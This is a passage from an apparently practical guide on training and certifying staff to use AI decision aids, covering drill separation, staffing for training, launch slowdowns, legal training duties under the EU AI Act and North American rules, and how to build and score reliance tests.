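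The practice fluids had neither a conspicuous mark nor a supply route separate from that of real medicines, and either might have been enough to prevent the mistake. A nurse could have rejected a bag with a large red warning, and a distributor that sold practice fluids only to training centres would not have offered them to clinics.

A week after the first report, Wallcur asked customers to return the bags, and a week later it began a formal recall. The US Food and Drug Administration also advised clinics to inspect their stock and remove practice products, in a notice that Fierce Pharma reprinted. A hospital that uses practice fluids in its own drills can make this search much easier by counting the bags out and back in.

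### Checks before training starts

Each of these cases suggests a barrier that an employer can test in advance.

| Barrier | Where it was missing | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate machines, or a link that carries data in only one direction | NORAD, November 1979 | Send an alarm and an order from the training system and confirm that neither reaches the live one |
| A permanent mark on every fictional case or product | The radar test of March 1980; the training saline | Print, forward and export a practice case and see whether the mark survives |
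| A safe mode that disables real actions | Hawaii | Try to send, order and release something in training mode, then restart the machine and see which mode it returns to |
| An announced start and end | Hawaii | Ask people on the incoming shift whether a drill is running and whom it involves |
| A counted clean-up | The training saline | Have someone outside the course search live records and storerooms for anything left over |

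Complete separation is the strongest of these, but a training copy often needs recent cases from the live system. A one-way link can supply them, but the equipment itself should block anything from travelling back. If any administrator can reverse the link by changing a setting, the employer has little more protection than NORAD's ban on connecting the test computer provided.

The mark should be in the data as well as on the screen, so that other software can recognise a fictional case. An employer can hide it from the operator during practice, as in threat image projection, but the system has to reveal it before a decision takes effect.

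A safe mode is itself dangerous if it disables the only terminal that can send a real warning. Another terminal should stay live during the exercise, staffed by someone who is not taking part.

Before the exercise, the instructor needs to list the training material so that it can all be cleaned up afterwards. Suppose a hospital drill uses 30 invented patients with four orders each and ten bags of practice fluid. After the drill, someone should account for all 30 records, 120 orders and ten bags. If they find only 118 orders, they should assume that the other two have reached a real pharmacy until they know otherwise. They should also check the aid's performance statistics and any data the supplier collects to improve it, because the invented patients could distort both long after the drill.

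### When a real event looks like a drill

Operators can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real event as part of an exercise, and the barriers can make this more likely. During NORAD's test on 6 March 1980, the notice and the lights helped everyone recognise the false data, but they would also have given officers a reason to doubt a real warning that arrived in the same few minutes.

Such coincidences are common in busy workplaces. If an emergency department receives 20 critically ill patients a week, at an even rate day and night, and runs a one-hour drill every week, about six of these patients a year will arrive during a drill.

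A history of false alarms adds to the danger. NORAD and the other command posts held 147 conferences on possible threats to North America between January 1979 and June 1980, and none of those threats was an attack. After the November incident, the State Department adviser Marshal Shulman complained of a disturbing "complacency" about handling false alerts. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, many officers took the alarm of June 1980 less seriously than the earlier one, although they still met to evaluate it.

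There is some evidence that NORAD's officers had not stopped paying attention. On 15 March 1980, nine days after the mistake with the switch, Soviet forces launched four missiles from submarines as part of their own training. At first it seemed that one might land in the United States, and the officers escalated the warning to a higher-level conference. But one case isn't enough to be sure. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after officers had identified the June data as false. They asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that followed stray data, but did not claim to know the answer.

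Before that alarm, SAC's duty officer alerted the crews at any sign of attack. Afterward, under most conditions, the officer had to compare NORAD's warning with the data coming directly from the sensors. Operators in a drill should similarly check evidence the exercise can't alter, such as the patient in the bed or an instrument outside the simulation, to decide whether an event is real, because guesses based on timing will sometimes be wrong. If they can't tell, they should treat the event as real.

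They also need a phrase reserved for real emergencies. "This is not a drill" is supposed to be that phrase, but the Hawaii supervisor's recording used it in a drill. Officers who hear it in exercises may ignore it during an attack. The FCC has since advised agencies not to use it in drills, according to AP's *Botched Hawaii missile alert prompts advice on alert drills*.

An instructor can rehearse the interruption by using the reserved phrase to stop one exercise partway through and timing the team's return to live work. The team should know beforehand that one of its drills will include this, or the rehearsal too will make people take the phrase less seriously. The end of every drill also needs an announcement that reaches the next shift, since people who think an exercise is still running may ignore the first real alarm after it.

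## Finding staff time and setting the start date

Training on a separate system still interrupts live work if nobody covers the trainees' posts. Threat image projection takes only about a minute an hour, but beginners need a course first. The employer therefore has to find the hours for that course before it can set a go-live date.

### How long it takes to train a control room

Suppose a control room fills ten posts around the clock. It employs 60 operators on 36-hour weeks, and leave and sickness take up 15% of their time.

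| | Hours a week |
|---|---|
| Contracted hours (60 × 36) | 2,160 |
| Leave and sickness (15%) | 324 |
| Hours available | 1,836 |
| Hours needed to fill the posts (10 × 168) | 1,680 |
| **Spare hours** | **156** |

If each operator needs 16 hours of training, the spare hours will cover the total of 960 hours in just over six weeks. An employer that wants to finish in three weeks has only 468 spare hours and must find another 492. These can come from overtime, at about eight hours per operator, or from backfill, meaning other staff cover the posts of operators in training. Without either, one of the ten posts would be empty almost around the clock for three weeks.

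A small rise in absence can make the training take much longer. If leave and sickness took up 20% of operators' time, only 48 hours a week would be spare and the training would last 20 weeks. At just over 22%, there would be no spare hours. An employer should use the absence figures for the months in which it plans to train, because an annual average doesn't show the peaks caused by summer holidays and winter flu.

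Even 156 hours is probably optimistic, since some of those hours already go to meetings and other compulsory courses. If an experienced operator teaches ten classes of six, the teaching takes another 160 hours, or a further week. Spare hours also tend to be scattered across the roster, perhaps one on a Tuesday night and two on a Sunday, so they can't be combined into a class. A computer-based course or a training copy makes better use of them because operators can practise alone.

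Backfill staff have to know the job as it is now, so they are likely to be former operators or people from a similar control room. Unless the employer also trains them on the aid, they can help only until go-live, but operators often need the most help in the weeks just after, when they are still slow.

### Forgetting before go-live

The six-week plan needs no overtime, but the operators who train first must wait more than a month to use what they have learned. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), which combines results from 457 reports, estimates that people who don't use a skill lose half of the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months, and half of the speed after about 13 months.

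If people forget at a steady rate, an operator who waits six weeks will lose about a tenth of the gain in accuracy. Avoiding that loss is a weak reason to pay for 492 hours of overtime. But in the control room with 20% absence, the first group would wait nearly 20 weeks and lose about a third of the gain. The loss would be about the same if the six-week plan went smoothly and the supplier then delivered the aid three months late.

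Operators may forget how to check an aid sooner than this estimate suggests, because it is for skills that involve some physical movement, while judging an aid's advice is mostly mental work. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 older articles and also found substantial loss without practice. The loss was greater for mental tasks than physical ones, and greater for accuracy than speed. These are averages over very different tasks, so an employer would need to retest its own operators after a delay to learn how fast they forget.

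Spreading the practice out should help, according to the research that Cormier and Fobes relied on in their plan for the CTX 5000. The airport screeners who improved so much with X-Ray Tutor practised in short sessions over months, but those studies did not compare them with screeners who did the same hours in one block. According to *Procedural skill retention and decay*, occasional chances to perform a skill may affect how quickly people lose it. That gives some support to spacing practice out, but an employer can't use it to decide how far apart to place the sessions.

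A concentrated course lets trainees work through long cases without stopping, and the employer has to arrange cover only once. A reasonable compromise for the control room would be a 14-hour course followed by a two-hour session for everyone in the last week before go-live. The total is still 960 hours, including 120 for the final sessions. The spare hours can cover those sessions in five or six days, so no operator goes more than about a week without practice before using the aid. The instructor can use the final session to go over the aid's failures again.

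### The London Ambulance Service in 1992

On 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service began relying fully on a new computer system to dispatch its ambulances. The software proposed a vehicle for each emergency, and the call taker could accept the proposal if the vehicle was within 11 minutes of the patient. Otherwise, a specialist called an allocator chose one.

South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993) found that much of the training took place well before the original start date of 8 January. The start then slipped by more than nine months, and the inquiry reported significant "skills decay" by the time staff had to use the system. Staff got some practice during 1992, when the service introduced parts of the system, but allocators still chose the vehicles and staff had paper copies to work from, so they were practising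 a different job. The software also kept changing after they had learned it.

The training was incomplete as well as early. Each control-room trainee and trainer signed a statement that the trainee had reached the agreed standard, but the inquiry found that the teaching was often inconsistent and sometimes incomplete. Some staff had not finished training when the system started. The service's systems manager had recommended a review of the training in March 1992, but the inquiry found no evidence that the project's managers acted on this.

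The service also trained control-room staff and ambulance crews separately, although each group depended on the other. Crews pressed buttons in their vehicles to report whether they were free, and a missed press could make the software lose track of an ambulance. The inquiry thought some joint sessions would have helped both groups understand this.

On launch day, the service changed almost everything else too. It rearranged the control room, took away the paper records, merged three regional operations into one and told staff to use only the vehicles that the software proposed. The system kept up while the morning was quiet. As calls increased, it lost track of more ambulances, then sent several to one incident or failed to choose the nearest. Warnings about these errors scrolled off the screens faster than staff could deal with them. Patients rang again to ask where their ambulance was,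 and the average time to answer a call peaked at around ten minutes. Yet the service carried fewer patients that day than on an average day in October. On the afternoon of 27 October, the service went back to choosing vehicles by hand.

Better training would probably not have prevented this launch from failing. The software needed nearly perfect information about every vehicle, and the service went live with 81 known problems outstanding, two of them severe. Operators who recognised a bad proposal no longer had the paper record to check it against. The inquiry noted that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death, despite newspaper stories at the time.

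The lesson about timing holds even if the software was the main cause. An employer should start the main course only once the aid has stopped changing and the go-live date is fairly firm. If the date then slips by more than a month or two, operators need another practice session before go-live, because a sign-off from months earlier is no evidence of what they can do now. In the control room above, that session would take less than a week of spare hours.

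The inquiry called the decision to introduce the whole system in one phase "misguided" and recommended proving each stage before starting the next. In the last stage, the software's proposals would at first go only to allocators, as suggestions, because allocators knew how to judge them. Call takers would act on the proposals only once everyone trusted them. Learning on Screen's *Don Page on the London Ambulance computer crash* (1993) summarises a radio interview in which Page, who led the inquiry, also called for introducing such systems in partnership with staff.

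### How far output falls after a launch

Even trained operators usually work more slowly at first. Most measurements of this slowdown come from hospitals that introduced new electronic record systems. Those systems change far more of a person's work than a single decision aid does, so an aid added to familiar screens should slow operators less.

*Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, a literature review, found four studies that measured how long clinicians spent with patients or in the record before and after a switch. Productivity fell immediately in all four. *Electronic medical record implementation in the emergency department in a low-resource country* followed a Lebanese hospital that had previously kept some records on paper. *VA's EHR transition and health professions trainee programs* used interviews with VA staff.

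| Where | What got worse | When it recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist eye practice | Productivity | Within six months |
| Intermountain Healthcare, emergency departments | Waits and length of stay | Within a year |
| Intermountain Healthcare, other measures | New-patient visits and laboratory orders | Not by the end of the study |
| Lebanese emergency department | Length of stay and time to decide on admission | After about six months |
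| VA programmes for trainee clinicians | Number of patients seen | Still low after ten months |

Two publications in the review found that laboratory and radiology results came back faster after a switch. But an employer that plans for only two slow weeks is likely to be badly wrong if its new system resembles those in the review.

Most of the learning may happen early. *Assessing Electronic Health Record (EHR) Use during a Major EHR Transition* tracked 141 clinicians at the VA's first site, the Spokane hospital whose training copy had fallen out of date. The time they spent in the record per patient fell steeply during the first four months, then more gradually over the rest of the year. Staff interviewed up to a year after go-live still complained about how the system worked.

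Some losses don't go away with practice. A supervisor in one of the VA training programmes said that slow-responding buttons limited even experienced users. In central Norway, hospitals and municipalities share a record system called Helseplattformen. Riksrevisjonen (2024), the Norwegian audit office, concluded that the system's introduction in Trondheim had threatened patient safety and was making treatment less efficient. *Helseplattformen har gjort helsepersonell mindre effektive* (2025) describes an outside report that found staff were still less efficient three years after the hospital launch, although cooperation between the hospitals and municipalities had improved.

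None of these studies separates the effect of training from the effect of the system. An employer can get some idea of which is responsible by recording output weekly, starting before go-live. If output is still rising, operators are probably still learning. If it has stayed flat below its old level for a couple of months, the employer should look for a fault in the aid or the procedure before paying for more lessons.

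### Starting all at once, in waves or with less work

These losses affect the choice of how to start. Suppose each operator in the control room does a fifth less work in the first weeks with the aid.

If all 60 start on the same day, their 1,836 available hours will produce only as much work as about 1,470 hours did before. The control room needs 1,680, so it will be about an eighth short even if it uses every spare hour. Starting together means everyone follows the same procedure from the first day, but a fault in the aid will affect every post at once, and nobody in the room will have used it in live work before.

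The control room could instead start using the aid in four waves of 15 operators. Each wave needs 240 hours of training, which takes about a week and a half, and can start using the aid as soon as it finishes. This avoids most of the forgetting without any overtime. The first wave can fill between two and three posts around the clock and later help colleagues.

The drawback is that operators work slowly when they are new to the aid, which uses up the hours set aside for training the next group. The first 15 operators would lose the equivalent of 92 hours a week, leaving 64 spare, so training the second group would take nearly four weeks unless the first had sped up by then. If both groups were still slow, the loss would exceed all the spare hours and the third group would have to wait. Training in waves therefore takes longer than the six weeks that the training alone requires, unless people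 who still work in the old way cover some of the hours.

Waves also suit some jobs better than others. A radiologist can use an aid while a colleague reads images without it. In an ambulance control room, two groups using different systems could each send a vehicle to the same patient, so it may be safer to divide the launch by function, as the London inquiry recommended.

Employers can combine either approach with a lighter workload. In *Practices Supporting Electronic Health Record Transitions*, a study of four American health systems, all four saw fewer patients around go-live, and staff universally appreciated it. One participant valued being able to extend the reduction when a clinic was still struggling after the second week. MOAA's *VA Resumes Rollout of New Electronic Medical Records System* reports that the VA's Michigan hospitals warned patients in 2026 to expect pharmacy delays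 and fewer appointments. In European air traffic control, Eurocontrol's *Transition Plan* treats a new control system as an event that may temporarily reduce capacity, and has the organisations involved agree beforehand on how to limit the effects.

A lighter workload protects the quality of the decisions, but it still interrupts live work and makes patients wait longer. An ambulance service can't postpone emergencies, so it has to add trained staff. London did this after the failure, when it put more call takers on every shift and cut waiting times significantly.

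The VA is now testing how quickly one wave of deployments can follow another. GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, published in November 2026, reports that the VA brought its new record system to 13 medical centres in six months, after taking more than three years to bring it to the first six. The VA plans 26 more in 2027. VA officials said that the four Michigan centres were generally meeting their performance targets, but a survey of users was incomplete. EconoTimes' *VA Plans 26 EHR Deployments in 2027 as GAO Flags Scheduling Gaps* (2026) reports that GAO had not assessed whether the performance measures were valid.

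The 13 centres started in four waves, roughly two months apart on average. The later centres went live before the Michigan centres had reached six months, the time recovery took in the eye practice and the Lebanese hospital. If Michigan's problems turn out to be slow ones, the VA will have repeated them at nine other centres. *Safety warnings went unresolved during VA health record modernization, former employee claims* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that a former employee of the supplier, Oracle, alleges the company laid her off for warning that inadequate training could put veterans at risk. This is one person's claim, but it concerns a problem that an unfinished user survey might reveal.

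### Commercial pressure to avoid simulator time

A supplier may also have its own reasons to keep training short, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. The aircraft's flight-control software, MCAS, played a part in two crashes that killed 346 people. MCAS was not a decision aid, because it pushed the nose down by itself instead of advising the pilots, but Boeing's approach to pilot training is still relevant here.

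Boeing's 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines would lower the price of each 737 MAX by $1 million if pilots needed additional training, Courthouse News reports. According to CBS News, simulator training could have cost Boeing up to $400 million on that contract alone. Boeing therefore wanted regulators to approve Level B training, which pilots could complete without a simulator. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* calls this a design objective for the aircraft. Regulators approved Level B training in August 2016, according to a Boeing employee's email cited in a U.S. House of Representatives hearing record.

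The incentive affected more than the length of the course. CBS News reports the committee's finding that Boeing tried not to present MCAS as a new function, partly because presenting it that way might have led to a simulator training requirement. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* reports that the company learned during development that pilots might not quickly diagnose the malfunction behind the accidents, but it changed neither the design nor the training.

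Simulator time might not have prevented the crashes, particularly if the exercises had left out that malfunction. Levin (2020) reports in *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* that the committee blamed a combination of failures by engineers, deception by the company and errors in government oversight.

If a supplier has to give the buyer a discount when operators need extra training, it has a reason to deny that they need any. An employer buying a decision aid would do better to include a fixed training allowance in the price and use its own operators' results on practice cases to decide how much of it they use. Employers also have a reason to understate the need for training, since each hour cut from the control room's course saves 60 hours of staff time, so the manager who pays for staff cover should not decide how long the course lasts.

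## Deciding who may start: legal requirements and tests

After the training, the employer has to decide which operators may use the aid in live work. Most rules written for AI require training in general terms and leave employers to judge whether it worked.

### The EU AI Act after the 2026 amendment

Article 4 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025 to everyone who supplies an AI system or uses one at work. It concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. Employers originally had to do their best to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Under the final text of the amendment from the Council of the EU (2026), they need only "support the development of AI literacy" and do not have to guarantee any particular level in any individual.

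The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms most. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, reports that the European Commission had wanted to remove the duty altogether, but the European Parliament insisted on keeping it in a weaker form. The new wording took effect on 27 July 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information site, calls this a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort. That slightly overstates the change, because the old article also asked only for best efforts, though it did at least name a level that a regulator could ask about.

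*AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, confirms that the law requires no standard course or certificate. It advises employers to record what they taught, to whom and for how long, and to check whether the teaching met its aims. It also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if someone is harmed. An employer could probably satisfy Article 4 with a general course like the text given to the Estonian students, which made them more suspicious of ChatGPT but no better at judging its advice.

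Articles 14 and 26 go further, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14, which is mainly about design, requires the supplier to build the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", in the wording on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Authority matters because overriding the aid takes more than skill. The article sets no training hours, syllabus or test. The only step it explicitly requires employers to complete before first using the system at a workplace is telling workers and their representatives about it.

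The amendment left this wording alone, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows, but it postponed both articles:

| Kind of high-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as recruitment, migration and dispatching emergency services | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
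| Models already on the market before those dates | Only after a significant change in design |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A private clinic could therefore buy another unit of an existing mammography aid in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26, as long as the design had not changed. The Commission may also relax Article 14 for products whose own safety rules protect people equally well, and has until August 2027 to specify which products qualify. It can't do the same for Article 26, because that article is not on the list of those it may limit. Neither article applies directly to baggage scanners, since the Act leaves aviation security equipment to that sector's own rules.

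### Canadian and American rules

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments that use software to make or support decisions about people's rights and benefits, even when an officer makes the final decision. It sorts systems into four impact levels. Level I decisions have little effect and are easy to reverse, while level IV decisions have very serious and irreversible effects.

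The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required no training at level I and only documentation at level II. Level III added compulsory courses, and level IV required recurring courses and a way to verify that staff had completed them. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), extended training to every level. At levels I and II, staff would learn in outline how to use and explain the system. At levels III and IV, they would also learn its technical aspects, and the training would recur. The draft dropped the requirement to verify completion. The adopted wording may differ from the draft, so a department should work from the amended directive.

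Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a pilot whose output affects real clients counts as live use, so the department running it must still meet these duties.

In the United States, memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, requires federal agencies to make sure that operators of "high-impact" AI have enough training to interpret its output and act on it. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum sets no minimum hours of training or pass mark. It replaced one that was a year old, so an agency should check whether it has itself been replaced before relying on it.

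Defence directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It calls for training that lets operators and commanders understand what the weapon's autonomy can and can't do in realistic conditions. That is roughly the understanding the Patriot crews of 2003 lacked, although they had passed their certification. The directive leaves the armed services to decide how to test for it. This directive, too, may have been revised since 2023.

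### How nuclear licensing differs

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each reactor operator individually. Under the long-standing rules in part 55 of its regulations, an applicant has to pass a written examination and an operating test. Section 55.46 requires the simulator used for that test to respond to the operator's actions as the plant would, in normal running and in accidents. The plant's owner has to keep testing the simulator and correct any differences, and so is legally required to look for the kind of drift that spoiled the training copy in Spokane. Once licensed, operators take an operating test every year. A presidential order of May 2025 required the commission to rewrite its regulations by November 2026, so the details may have changed.

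| Rule | Content | Hours | Test of the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Depends on the staff and the setting | None | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Whatever overseeing the system requires | None | None |
| Canada's directive, 2024 draft | Broad topics, by impact level | None | None |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Interpreting and acting on the output | None | No pass mark |
| US directive 3000.09 | Capabilities and limits of the weapon's autonomy | None | No pass mark |
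| US reactor licensing | Set topics | Depends on the plant's approved programme | Written examination and operating test |

Regulators can write an examination for reactor operators because there are few control rooms and the work in them is similar. They could hardly write one for every hospital, benefits office and dispatch centre, so most employers will have to write their own.

### Poor substitutes for a test

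Attendance is the easiest thing to record, but it proves little about whether an operator is ready to start. All the Pakistani doctors had completed a course, and the flawed recommendations still lowered their scores. The London ambulance staff had signed statements that they had reached the required standard.

Trainees' satisfaction with the course is no better as a test of whether they are ready to start. They can say whether the instructor was clear, but they can't report errors they never noticed. They may well prefer a course in which the aid always works to one that exposes their mistakes.

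Asking operators how far they trust the aid does not show whether they rely on it appropriately, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments that measured what people did with an AI's advice. An operator may trust a system because it tends to agree with them, whether or not both are right, or may distrust it and have to use it anyway. In the Berlin experiments, participants kept doing the extra checking after their trust had recovered, so a trust questionnaire would have missed it.

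### Building the test

The test cases have to be new to the trainees. Whoever builds the course should set these cases aside before writing the lessons, or instructors will end up teaching the answers. The employer needs at least two versions of the test, of similar difficulty, because people talk to colleagues who haven't taken it yet. The test answers have to be as well founded as those in a training copy.

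As in practice, right and wrong advice should arrive in an unpredictable order, and the test should cover each of the aid's functions. For the baggage scanner, this means four kinds of bag. Suppose two screeners take a test of 300 bags at an airport where screeners may clear a marked bag themselves:

| Kind of bag | Number | Screener A's mistakes | Screener B's mistakes | Type of mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
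| Explosive, no mark | 30 | 30 | 6 | Over-reliance (omission error) |
| Harmless, marked | 30 | 30 | 9 | Over-reliance (commission error) |
| Explosive, marked | 60 | 0 | 6 | Under-reliance |
| Harmless, no mark | 180 | 0 | 45 | Under-reliance (needless search) |
| **Share of all bags right** | | **80%** | **78%** | |

Screener A followed all of the scanner's advice and cleared every bomb it missed, yet has the higher total, because the total mostly reflects the scanner's accuracy. The share of advice that each screener followed would be just as uninformative, because it doesn't distinguish good advice from bad. The employer has to keep the four scores separate. Even researchers often measure only one of the two errors, following bad advice or rejecting good advice. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 of the 22 studies reported a score called over-reliance and eight reported under-reliance.

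These scores don't explain why someone followed wrong advice. Screener B may have cleared six bombs because the missing rectangle was reassuring, or because B can't recognise that type of bomb. A two-step test can separate the two. The screener judges the image without marks, then sees the marks and may change the decision. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, set out two scores for this, which an earlier research group had proposed:

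*relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected ÷ wrong first answers where the aid was right*

*relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ right first answers where the aid was wrong*

A perfect operator would score 1 on both. If a screener first recognised 20 of the bombs that the scanner missed, then cleared five of them after seeing no rectangle, relative self-reliance on those bags would be 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. Cases where the operator's first answer agrees with the aid don't count, because nobody can tell whether the operator relied on the aid or held the same view.

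Twenty of the 22 studies in the review used this two-step method, but it shouldn't be an employer's only test. Asking for a decision before showing the aid's output forces the operator to search the whole image, and the main danger when an aid flags nothing is that the operator won't search. The main test should therefore show the aid's output at the same point as in live work. A short two-step test can follow for anyone whose result is hard to interpret.

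### How many errors a test needs

A perfect score on a short test is weaker evidence than it looks. An operator who misses a share *p* of the aid's errors has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of catching *n* in a row. For an operator who misses 26% of errors, the chance of catching ten in a row is about one in 20. Catching all ten errors planted in a test therefore rules out only miss rates above 26%, by the usual 95% standard.

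| Planted errors, all caught | Highest miss rate still plausible | Cases needed if the aid is right in 80% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 50 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 150 |
| 59 | 5% | 295 |
| 299 | 1% | 1,495 |

The calculation assumes that the planted errors are a fair sample of the aid's errors. If the instructor picked 59 obvious ones, a perfect score doesn't show whether the operator would catch subtle ones. The numbers also apply to each function separately. The 300-bag test above has 30 missed explosives and 30 false marks, so a perfect screener would have shown a miss rate below 9.5% on each.

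Whether this test is practical depends on how long each case takes. At ten seconds a bag, it lasts 50 minutes. At the pace of the AutoCAMS practice sessions, 150 cases would take 15 hours, nearly as long as the control room's whole course. An employer with slow cases has to accept weaker evidence about each person. It can spread the test out, with ten errors at the end of the course, ten in the last week before go-live and ten in the first months afterwards, but the operator will already be making live decisions when the last ten appear.

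Pooling results is another option. If 60 operators each face ten errors, their 600 answers are enough to show whether the course works, especially if they don't all see the same ten cases. But a good average doesn't show which operators, if any, are dangerous.

### Setting the pass mark

Requiring a perfect score on a long test would fail many good operators. Someone who misses only 2% of the aid's errors has a 70% chance of missing at least one on a test that contains 59. In many jobs, even a 2% miss rate is out of reach. The very experienced radiologists described in the first section got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the aid's suggestion was wrong.

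A sensible starting point is what experienced operators achieve on the same cases without the aid. If they recognise about 90% of the bombs that the scanner misses, a trainee who falls well short of that with the scanner is either less skilled or being misled by it. The employer might then require 80%, to allow for bad luck. How well that works depends on the length of the test:

| Share of the aid's misses the operator really catches | Chance of passing with 8 of 10 | Chance of passing with 24 of 30 |
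|---|---|---|
| 90% | 93% | 97% |
| 80% | 68% | 61% |
| 70% | 38% | 16% |
| 60% | 17% | 2% |

The short test passes more than a third of the operators who catch only 70%. The longer one is much better at stopping them, but an operator who passes with exactly 24 of 30 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 36%. If that rate is intolerable, the employer needs a second safeguard, such as another examination of difficult cases, because no practical test can rule it out.

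Each of the four scores needs its own minimum, so that an operator who lets bombs through cannot pass by keeping the queue moving quickly. The employer should set these minimums before anyone takes the test, because once the results are in and go-live is a week away, there will be strong pressure to accept 21 out of 30 as good enough.

### More errors than in live work

A test with 60 wrong outputs in 300 bags is far harsher than live work, where operators may go days before the aid misses something. This difference distorts the test results.

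The mix of cases changes which operator looks better. Apply the two screeners' scores to the 10,000 cases in the earlier worked example, where the aid marks 90 of the 100 threats, misses ten and gives 495 false alarms:

| | Threats cleared | Harmless cases held |
|---|---|---|
| Screener A | 10 | 495 |
| Screener B | 11 | about 2,500 |

Screener B caught most of the unmarked bombs in the test, but in this mix of cases B would let through slightly more threats than A, because true alarms are nine times as common as unmarked bombs and B ignores one in ten true alarms. B would also hold five times as many harmless bags. Neither is ready to start, because A has to learn to search unmarked bags and B needs practice with true alarms and ordinary harmless bags. An employer that keeps the scores separate can and should do this calculation for its own mix of cases before setting the minimums.

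The other distortion is harder to correct. Trainees expect to find errors in the test, just as they expect to find threats on a course with extra ones. The test therefore measures how well operators perform when they are alert, and they will probably perform worse in live work. Telling trainees that the test contains extra errors is only fair, but it doesn't remove this effect.

For this reason, some checking has to continue after go-live. Airports can use their projection hit rates, and other employers can re-examine a random sample of cases in which the operator agreed with the aid. Article 26 will require users of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and these may show whether operators still open the evidence.

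### What to do with those who fail

Letting people retake the test until they pass defeats its purpose. An operator who catches 70% of the aid's misses has a 16% chance of passing the 30-error test on one attempt, but a 41% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. On the ten-error test, the chance of passing at least once in three attempts is 76%. Each retake should follow more training and use new cases, and the employer should consider all the attempts together.

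The pattern of mistakes shows what to teach. An operator who can't recognise the threats even without the aid needs ordinary skills training. One who can, but defers to the aid when it is wrong or rejects its good advice, needs more practice with cases of that kind. If a third of the class fails, the fault is probably in the course or the aid. If nearly everyone misses the same case, the screen may not show the evidence they needed.

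Meanwhile, those who failed can work without the aid if the old procedure still exists, or use it while a colleague checks every decision. Either arrangement takes staff time. The control room in the previous section has 156 spare hours a week, and each operator works about 31 hours after leave and sickness. If six of the 60 failed and could not work after go-live, the room would lose about 186 hours a week and be short of staff. A manager who expects this can train early enough to leave time for retakes, or start with fewer posts.

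### When to test again

A pass applies to one version of the aid, one kind of work and a limited time. Canada's guide says a department must treat an existing system as new after certain changes, including better analytical capabilities, a different population of clients and use for a different service. Routine maintenance, security patches and a move to another server do not count. The list concerns the system's compliance, not its operators, but it is a good basis for deciding when to retest operators.

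The list is too lenient in exempting retraining on new data as long as the model's capabilities don't change significantly. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 people diagnosed colds, influenza and dengue fever with an AI tool. One version was trained on balanced data and the other on data with too many dengue cases. People using the skewed version were worse at adjusting their reliance to whether the advice was right. The participants were members of the public working online, so professionals may cope better. Still, an employer should treat a retrained model as new until it has compared the old and new models' answers on a fixed set of cases.

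| What has changed | What to do |
|---|---|
| A security patch or a new server | Confirm that the aid's answers are the same |
| A few answers differ | Brief the operators and let them practise on those cases |
| The alarm threshold, or the kind of error the aid makes | Retest the function concerned |
| The population, or the task | Run a full retest with cases from the new work |
| Go-live slips by more than a month or two, or an operator is away that long | Hold a practice session, then a short retest |
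| A serious error, or a sudden change in how often operators override the aid | Find the cause, then retest the people it affects |

The same applies when a change makes the aid more accurate.

Retesting also takes time. The 50-minute test would take 60 operators 50 hours in total, about a third of the control room's spare hours for a week. If the supplier updates its model every month, an employer can't retest operators after each update. The contract can instead require the supplier to keep the version fixed for six months or a year, apart from security patches, and to deliver the next one early enough for operators to practise on it.
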